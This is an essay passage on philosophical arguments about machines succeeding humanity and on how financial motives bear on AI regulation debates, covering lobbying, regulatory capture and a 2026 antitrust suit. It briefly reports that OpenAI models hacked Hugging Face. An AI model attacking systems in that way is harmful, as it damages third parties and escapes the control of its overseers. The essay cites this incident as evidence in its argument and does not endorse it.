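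Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, finds a deeper problem with treating the bias as extra value. If an existing thing is worth *x* and gets a bonus Δ(*x*) for existing, something worth *y* should replace it only when *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*). But the replacement also gets a bonus once it exists. Suppose humanity is worth 100, every bonus is 10, and people could build mediocre machines worth 105 or excellent ones worth 112. They should refuse the mediocre machines and accept the excellent ones. But if somebody builds the mediocre ones anyway, those count for 115, so nobody should replace them with the excellent ones.

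Bader was not writing about AI, but the puzzle means that value conservatism would protect even a badly chosen successor once it existed. He would prefer to say that existing things have a status that others must respect, rather than extra value.

### What the reason protects

In his later paper, Nebel separates three versions of value conservatism, which have very different consequences for humanity.

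Cohen's version, existential conservatism, protects any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel thinks it goes wrong when somebody has just replaced the original. Suppose All Souls College became a Christian rock label last week, and the label has some value. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the label but none to bring back the college, which is hardly what a conservative would want. By the same reasoning, if machines had replaced humanity last week, it would favour keeping the machines over bringing back humanity.

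Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel finds in Scheffler's work, is the view that we have reason to protect valuable things that people actually value. Valuing something involves attachment, and Scheffler thinks nobody can be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. People could therefore value humanity in a way they can't yet value its successors. Nebel objects that this view leaves out valuable things that nobody values, such as a remote ecosystem whose beauty no one has noticed.

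He prefers object-affecting conservatism, the view that some things are worth caring about for their own sake and that we have reason to preserve them when that is good for them. A person is the clearest example. If living another thirty years would make a woman's life better, killing her to make room for someone happier does her no good, and her replacement's happiness doesn't compensate her for the years she loses.

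Nebel doesn't discuss machine successors, but his view protects everyone now alive much more firmly than it protects the species. He relies on the principle that nobody can be better off for having come into existence, so people not yet conceived have no claim to be born, and machines not yet built have no claim to be built. If everyone died of old age and machines took over the empty cities, no person would have lost anything his view protects.

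That would change if life could go well or badly for humanity itself. Nebel is inclined to think it can for ecosystems and friendships, so perhaps it can for a species too. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu are more doubtful, because there are many particular human beings but no abstract "humanity". Cohen's own view has a similar gap. According to Bader, it covers future things only if their existence doesn't depend on the choice we are making. If people can choose succession, the existence of future humans depends on that choice, so on this reading Cohen's view doesn't cover them.

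### Whose attachments count

Quigley bases the reason for keeping things on people's attachment to them. People grow attached to the things in their lives, even those with no special value, like Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, and losing them hurts. Quigley thinks people should keep this disposition, within limits, because someone who is always ready to replace what they have with something better will rarely be content. His account also covers the college that became a record label. Its members would want the old college back at first, but less so as they got used to the change.

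On this account, everyone's attachments count. The loss of a church harms the people who love it, so even an atheist has reason not to demolish it. But Quigley offers no conservative reason to save something nobody is attached to.

Quigley does not apply this to humanity's survival, but someone easily could. Billions of people are attached to their families, their languages and the hope of grandchildren, and these attachments would count against replacing humanity. The attachments some people have formed to AI companions would also count, as a reason for keeping the companions. Quigley allows that someone who has spent years designing a dream house has a special reason to want that house built, rather than a slightly better one. A researcher who has spent a career imagining machine successors might claim a similar reason to want them built. Quigley thinks all such attachments should be weighed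 together with everything else that matters, and the researcher would be heavily outnumbered by people attached to human life continuing.

Attachments last only as long as the people who have them, though. If each generation cared a little less than the last about having human descendants, this reason for keeping humanity would weaken and could disappear without anybody suffering a painful loss. I think this is the most serious weakness in using attachment to defend a species.

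### A last generation

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people should arrange their own extinction. Shiller starts from the claim that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with fairly little sacrifice. Engineers may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including traits that would give those beings better lives than ours. The beings could then use the planet's resources to live well. Nobody would have to die early, because people could stop having children.

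Someone who accepts Nebel's principle can answer that beings who don't exist have no claim to be created. But Shiller's starting point is hard to give up. Most people think they should leave a decent climate to whoever is alive in 2200, even though they don't know who that will be.

The weaker premise is that we would lose little. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines learning that you will live out your natural life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He also imagines, following P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, that everyone has become infertile, so the people now alive will be the last. No one dies early in the second story, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist might see little point in cancer research that could take fifty years. He concludes that the existence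 of strangers not yet born matters to us more than we realise, and in some ways more than our own survival.

If Scheffler is right, Shiller's last generation would lose a great deal. But Scheffler is conjecturing about how people would feel, and in his stories nobody is left to carry anything on. Some people would mind less if conscious machines succeeded them. A mathematician might be content for a machine to finish her proof, but a cancer researcher would still have no future patients. Much would depend on whether people saw the machines as heirs or as strangers, and Richard Sutton says they can choose.

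### Taking humanity's side

Shiller's argument gives no extra weight to being human. Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism," a word Richard Ryder coined in 1970. Peter Singer made the term famous by arguing that discounting a being's suffering because of its species is as arbitrary as discounting it because of race.

Bernard Williams defended taking humanity's side in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He thought people could favour human beings without believing that humans matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anyone could matter or not. He also denied that this preference works like racism. Racists who have to justify themselves usually cite something other than skin colour, such as a false claim about intelligence. "She's a human being", by contrast, is a reason people give openly and others accept without further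 justification.

Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask a human who agreed with them.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to shame anyone who doubts their own group. The reply is strong because a loyal racist could ask that question too. Loyalty can still be reasonable within limits. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not take a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, loyalty to humanity might entitle people to go on living on their planet and having children, but not to torment conscious machines or ignore what happens to them.

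The comparison with racism does not apply to part of Cohen's case. If human beings deserve preserving as the particular valuable creatures they are, a visiting alien has the same reason to preserve them, and humans have the same reason not to replace a population of conscious machines. Cohen's additional reason for keeping human beings, that "they are us", favours our own kind and needs the sort of defence that Williams offered.

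Religious believers have another reason to reject replacing humanity. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) belongs to a Catholic tradition which holds that every person has dignity because God created people in his image. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from 2025, adds that this dignity does not depend on a person's skills or achievements. On this view, a machine that thought faster or felt more joy would have no better claim to the world than a newborn baby. Nebel mentions a similar secular view, held by Immanuel Kant's followers, that people have a dignity rather than a price. He treats this dignity as a status, not as an amount that a better candidate could exceed. But he leaves open which things have the status, so conscious machines might have it too.

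### Changing people instead of replacing them

Cohen wanted people to stay recognisably as they are. He said he would not want to remove all bad human traits, such as envy, because they are part of the package that we cherish. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu concluded that this does not amount to a general objection to human enhancement.

They point out that enhancement may itself conserve something. Their character Edward takes drugs that add thirty years to his life and stop him from ageing, so he keeps the memory and strength he would otherwise have lost. Charles takes a drug that reduces his pathological envy, because the envy is ruining a marriage he values much more. Other considerations can also outweigh the reason to conserve what exists. If people could avoid destroying themselves only by becoming less aggressive, a conservative should presumably prefer that change to extinction.

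Existing things can also change a great deal without ceasing to be what they are. All Souls remained All Souls when it replaced quills with typewriters and later with computers. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would damage its character even if it took a century to build. Pugh and his colleagues call the acceptable changes "organic". A change is organic, whatever its speed, if it doesn't break people's sense of a shared history with the thing. They admit that this is a matter of degree and that they have not defined it precisely.

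They also separate improving something from replacing it. A wife may show love for her husband by wanting him to be less envious, but not by wanting a different husband. Succession is replacement, so value conservatism counts against it much more clearly than against enhancement. But the line between the two may be hard to hold when change is gradual, as it was for Cohen's ghastly man, who changed one piece at a time. If each generation added a few more implants than the one before, people might never feel a break, even though the last generation had no biological parts.

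Danaher argues in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that conservatives should want some enhancement, because other technologies already threaten what they value. Automation could take away work, which gives people mastery and a place in their community as well as an income. Governments increasingly use algorithms that citizens can't understand or challenge. In Massachusetts, for example, a facial recognition system looked for drivers with false identities, and an automatic letter cancelled the licence of anyone it flagged. Assistants and household robots may also leave people with fewer achievements they can call their own.

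Danaher thinks enhanced people could keep up with machines. His example is a surgeon whose hospital plans to replace her with a more precise robot. If the hospital instead invested in drugs that steadied her hands and reduced her fatigue, patients might do just as well, and she would keep the work she has built her life around. Citizens with better memory and reasoning might likewise follow what an automated government was doing.

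He accepts that a conservative would ideally resist both automation and enhancement, but doubts that anyone can stop automation. Some object that machines are improving much faster than drugs and implants, but he replies that this strengthens his case, because a greater threat makes the remedy more urgent. I don't find this convincing, since urgency doesn't make a slow remedy work in time. The enhanced surgeon also still needs a salary, while the computing that could replace her may keep getting cheaper.

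Even if enhancement did keep pace, conservatives might still lose what they set out to save. To compete with a robot that improved every year, the surgeon would soon need more than steadier hands. She would need implants, then better ones, and eventually artificial substitutes for parts of her brain. She would still have her job, but she would have become very like the man Cohen found ghastly.

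## What motives show about calls to restrict technology

G. A. Cohen did not stand to make money from keeping his college as it was. But when people ask governments to restrict a technology, many supporters and opponents stand to profit if their side wins. In the argument over AI, each side now accuses the other of having such a financial interest. We can use people's motives to help decide how far to trust their word, but not to determine whether a machine is dangerous.

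### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses fighting costly rules. As Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and some businesses feared he would get rid of the rules.

He explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them too, because their legal competitors had to close. Legislators could not easily tell voters that the laws were meant to help bootleggers, and Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' interest might not have been enough to win a ban without the Baptists.

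Yandle thought businesses had always wanted this kind of help. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard. His theory helps explain why such rules pass and why they are so hard to repeal, since both groups defend them. It doesn't show whether the rules are good. If Sunday drinking ruined families, closing the bars may have helped them, even though bootleggers profited from the closures.

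### The war on margarine

Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor, collected cases like this in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). According to TWAS, a science academy he belonged to, Juma thinks that people, like the Luddites, fear new technologies mostly because they could lose something, such as an income or a way of life, and not because the technologies are new.

Margarine is one of his best examples. A French chemist invented it in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, and Americans were eating it by 1873. It was naturally white and sold poorly until manufacturers dyed it yellow (*Butter-in-Law*, Distillations, 2014). Dairy farmers then lobbied Congress, which imposed a tax of two cents a pound in 1886 (Lane, *Stomping the Margarine*, 2022). National Geographic lists six states that banned margarine outright, and quotes a governor of Minnesota who blamed it on "depraved human genius".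 By the early 1900s coloured margarine carried a federal tax of ten cents a pound, and more than thirty states had banned the colouring. Smugglers went to prison for supplying coloured margarine, while some companies stayed within the law by selling white margarine with a packet of dye.

The farmers had a legitimate complaint, because some sellers passed margarine off as butter. NMPF's *Dairy Defined* (2020), from the dairy producers' trade association, still defends the 1886 law as protection against falsely labelled food. A labelling rule would have dealt with that, but Congress also taxed people who sold margarine honestly, yet it let butter makers dye their own product yellow in winter, when it was paler. New Hampshire required sellers to colour margarine pink until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1898.

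In 1943 economists at Iowa State College recommended margarine in a wartime pamphlet. The Cato Institute's review of Juma's book describes how the dairy industry pressed the college's president to suppress the pamphlet. Theodore Schultz, who led the economists and later won a Nobel prize, left for Chicago.

Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and in 1967 Wisconsin became the last state to allow the colouring. In the 1990s, researchers linked heart disease to trans fats, which were common in margarine. The farmers of 1886 could not have known this, because manufacturers did not adopt the process that creates most of these fats until the twentieth century. Dairy farmers in the 1990s had the same interest as the farmers of 1886, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss the new research because it suited them.

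### Nuclear power and human genes

Robin Hanson attributes calls to restrict technology more to dread than to profit. In an April 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that most people stay calm about the distant future because they dismiss vivid descriptions of it as science fiction, and that when they do believe one, they try to stop it from coming true. He says the public pictured a nuclear future unusually vividly fifty years ago and "basically voted no", and that something similar has happened more recently with human genetic engineering. He fears people will now reject AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress stops.

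In 1976 seven American states held referendums on restricting nuclear power, and voters rejected the restrictions in all seven. Orders for new reactors had already collapsed, from about forty in 1973 to a handful in 1975. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, interest rates were high, and reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised. The accident at Three Mile Island didn't happen until 1979. Fear may still have contributed to the collapse, because some of the extra cost came from safety rules that regulators tightened under public pressure.

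Hanson's account fits voters elsewhere better. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 against starting up a finished reactor, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. But France, where people had heard much the same warnings, built more than fifty reactors.

The evidence on safety mostly supports Hanson. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mainly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost many lives as a result. However, these figures leave out the roughly 350,000 people who had to move because of Chernobyl. People in 1976 also didn't have such a long safety record to consult.

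In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 96 countries with a policy on starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and 75 of them prohibited it. There were good medical reasons for the bans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. He had not reproduced the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and nobody knew what his changes would do. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

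Public support for human genetic engineering depends on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72 per cent of Americans approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19 per cent approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. People had also vividly imagined "test-tube babies" before the first was born, healthy, in 1978, and more than ten million others have followed. So vividly imagining a technology doesn't reliably lead people to reject it. Accidents, costs and how the technology works out in practice seem to matter at least as much.

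### The charge of regulatory capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI companies, applies Yandle's scheme to AI. He describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and the Bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and free software. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the law Congress passed left those banks bigger than before. A month after the essay appeared, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel".

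Andreessen grants that attacking people's motives is not enough. He also argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is only mathematics and code and isn't alive. That argument deserves an answer whoever makes it, and a fairly good one is that software doesn't have to be alive to act against someone. A chess program will take your queen if that helps it win, and OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face.

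Andreessen also suggests that researchers who worry about their own inventions are boasting about how important those inventions are, and that safety experts are "paid to be doomers". But being paid to worry about a danger doesn't make it imaginary. Cardiologists are paid to worry about heart disease, which is real. Dismissing people's arguments because they profit from them would also discredit Andreessen, who earns money when AI companies grow.

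In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it was supposed to control. A firm can gain even from a rule it has to obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily absorb that, but a startup with $10 million would lose half its revenue and might close.

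Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

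The exemption strongly answers the claim about startups, since the startup with $10 million in revenue would pay nothing. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was acting against its own interest. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did, so the law probably cost it little. It had been less supportive of a stricter bill the year before. Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about that bill because its precise tests might soon go out of date. Anthropic did lose revenue from China, but it also lobbies on export controls, and limits on selling chips to China hold back its Chinese competitors.

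Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the government, and said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that San Francisco has many rules for restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but argued that the public is still better off with food safety laws. This seems right. A rule that favours large firms does some harm, but it may still be justified if the danger is serious enough.

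Some of the people who want limits on AI have no AI company to protect from competition, though they may have other motives, such as winning votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause in AI development and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Compact sees this as the conservative instinct of a socialist who prefers familiar problems to unknown ones.

### An alleged agreement to slow down

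On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

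The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but they don't mind if a company slows down by itself. Their lead lawyer also acknowledges the danger, saying AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements between companies were allowed to govern its safety.

It is hard to tell a cartel from a safety agreement, because in both cases rivals agree to do less than they otherwise would. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but whichever slows down alone will lose its customers to the other. Neither will slow down without an agreement, so telling each to act alone won't help. Employees of several leading companies described this problem in July, when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But an agreement could also save the companies a lot of money, because they could all train fewer models without losing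 customers.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' motives than the fact that they had agreed. Companies worried about safety might delay a model until it passed certain tests, but they would have no reason to agree on prices. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. A secret cartel would not ask for permission, but the kind of cartel Andreessen has in mind would welcome government approval. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages the companies from cooperating on safety.

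President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). He could say the same about any proposal, so the accusation doesn't help distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

### Who profits without limits

Opponents of regulation have at least as much money at stake. Venture capitalists such as Andreessen and Sacks can lose their investments if new rules delay the companies they fund. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it gains when more people build and use AI. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not join them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied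 trying to protect the company's closed models from competition. Amodei and Nvidia may both be sincere, but their positions also suited their businesses.

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that between April and June 2026 Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Only part of this money went towards opposing or supporting safety rules, because companies also lobby on issues such as data centres and taxes.

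They spend much more on elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z set out to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who proposed them. The largest network, Leading the Future, faced a smaller one called Public First, which favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature and who lost his primary.

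Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Even if this was legal, a group that makes its spending hard to trace may suspect that voters would trust its advertisements less if they knew who was paying. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and that most of the money spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

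All this spending shows that the companies expect regulation to be expensive for them, but not whether it would be good or bad for everyone else.

### Whether successionism is a comfort

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that the belief that machines should replace us spreads partly because it relieves distress, a motive that has little to do with money.

His example is someone who works on making AI more powerful and has heard the argument that powerful AI could end humanity. Like almost everyone, this person wants to think of himself as good. He may also be sad that machines will outdo him at the things he is proud of, and he has grown up believing that technology makes life better. These thoughts are hard to reconcile. If he decides that AIs are humanity's children and deserve to inherit the world, the conflict goes away, because he can then believe that he is a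 hero, that history is on his side, and that the future will be good.

Kulveit thinks this belief could have arisen without anyone designing it. People combine old ideas, such as Hans Moravec's "mind children" and the campaign against speciesism, in many ways, and they repeat the combinations that make them feel better. He expects the belief to appeal most to people who work closest to advanced AI. He also notes that these people can comfort themselves in other ways, such as by deciding that the risk is low or that the good guys should build AI first.

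He offers no measurements. Successionism is also less common among AI researchers than those other comforts, so distress alone can't explain who becomes a successionist. He says he is asking why the belief spreads, not whether it is true, although he thinks it is false and dangerous.

One reader objected that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Fear of AI can also make a person feel like a hero, and it gives worried people a community and a purpose. The reader thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit agreed that he should have used several examples, and said he also had notes on the spread of "doom". He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, people who lose faith in successionism after reading his essay may not have learned anything about whether it is true, because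 they might have lost faith in a true belief just as easily.

### What a bad motive can show

Kulveit's essay could be the start of a debunking argument. The philosopher Guy Kahane explained in 2011 that such an argument needs two premises: that a particular cause produced a belief, and that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Even if both are true, the person may have some other reason for the belief.

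Richard Joyce, another philosopher, imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came only from the pill, you should stop relying on it until you had checked a history book, where you would find that Napoleon did lose.

Both premises need evidence. To debunk successionism, Kulveit would have to show that successionists believe it because of distress and have no good arguments for it. To debunk fear of AI, Andreessen would have to show that people fear it because of their salaries, which would be hard to show about the many people who earn nothing from their worry.

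Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. If an AI company publishes a proof that a certain safety method can't work, a mathematician can look for a mistake without knowing what the company hopes to gain. If the company says only that its unreleased model frightened its engineers, outsiders have to take its word, so it is reasonable to ask about its motives.

We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs, to work out how a motive affects the weight of testimony. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous, and a firm that would profit from regulation warns you about it. You estimate that the firm would give this warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. Now suppose the warning comes from someone who will lose money by giving it. Such people often stay silent, so you put the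 probabilities at 0.3 and 0.05. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such technologies, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Who warns | Warnings about the 100 dangerous technologies | Warnings about the 900 safe ones | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that would profit | 60 | 450 | 60/510, or about 12% |
| Someone who will lose money | 30 | 45 | 30/75, or 40% |

The firm's warning raises your belief in the danger from 10 per cent to only about 12, because the firm would probably have said much the same thing anyway. The warning from the speaker who stands to lose by giving it raises your belief to 40 per cent, although this speaker is only half as likely as the firm to warn you about a real danger. The difference arises because the firm is only 1.2 times as likely to give its warning when the danger is real as when it is not, while the other speaker is 6 times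 as likely. The firm's warning is still weak evidence of danger, so it is a mistake to treat a self-interested warning as proof of safety.

Reassurance works in the same way. Suppose a company that would lose money from regulation has a 95 per cent chance of calling its product safe if it is safe, and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. If you initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the product was dangerous, the company's statement that it is safe lowers your estimate to about 9.5 per cent.

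If a second person also warned you to their own disadvantage, having reached that view independently, your belief would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They work together and read the same arguments, so their signatures count for much less than 1,200 independent warnings would.

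### Questions to put to both sides

The probabilities in the example are invented, and in real cases people have to estimate them from what they know about the speaker. It helps to ask whether the speaker has something to lose by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he could not have counted on that. The employees who signed the July statement took a smaller risk, since some of their bosses signed it too. Many probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, but they were asking only for the means to slow down later. Altman had long favoured fast progress, but after the Hugging Face attack he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's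 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This carried more weight from him than it would have from a lifelong critic.

A company that takes a loss for its stated views may still be acting out of self-interest, because the reputation it earns can pay off later. It therefore helps to check whether the speaker held the view before having anything to gain from it. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic. Andreessen was enthusiastic about new technology long before he invested in AI, and helped to write one of the first popular web browsers in the early 1990s. So neither seems to have made up his opinions for money. But they disagree about the danger and can't both be right, so a view can be sincere and still be wrong. People also choose work that fits what they already believe, so a financial interest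 is sometimes the result of an opinion rather than its cause.

The rule someone proposes can reveal more about their motives than their biography does. If dairy farmers had cared only about fraud, clear labels would have satisfied them. Someone who fears that AI will help people make biological weapons should want to test every model capable of it, including their own company's. If they wanted to restrict only open-weight models, they would need to explain why, though they could reasonably answer that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Opponents of regulation should be judged the same way. Anyone who complains that fifty states will write fifty different laws should accept one good national law. Those who say that safety rules will let China win should also be wary of selling China advanced chips, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks.

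Finally, people can check whether they are equally suspicious of everyone. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because it spent $1.97 million on lobbying in three months should remember that Meta spent about three times as much. A reader who distrusts an investor for owning shares but not a safety researcher for earning a salary, or the reverse, should be able to explain why.
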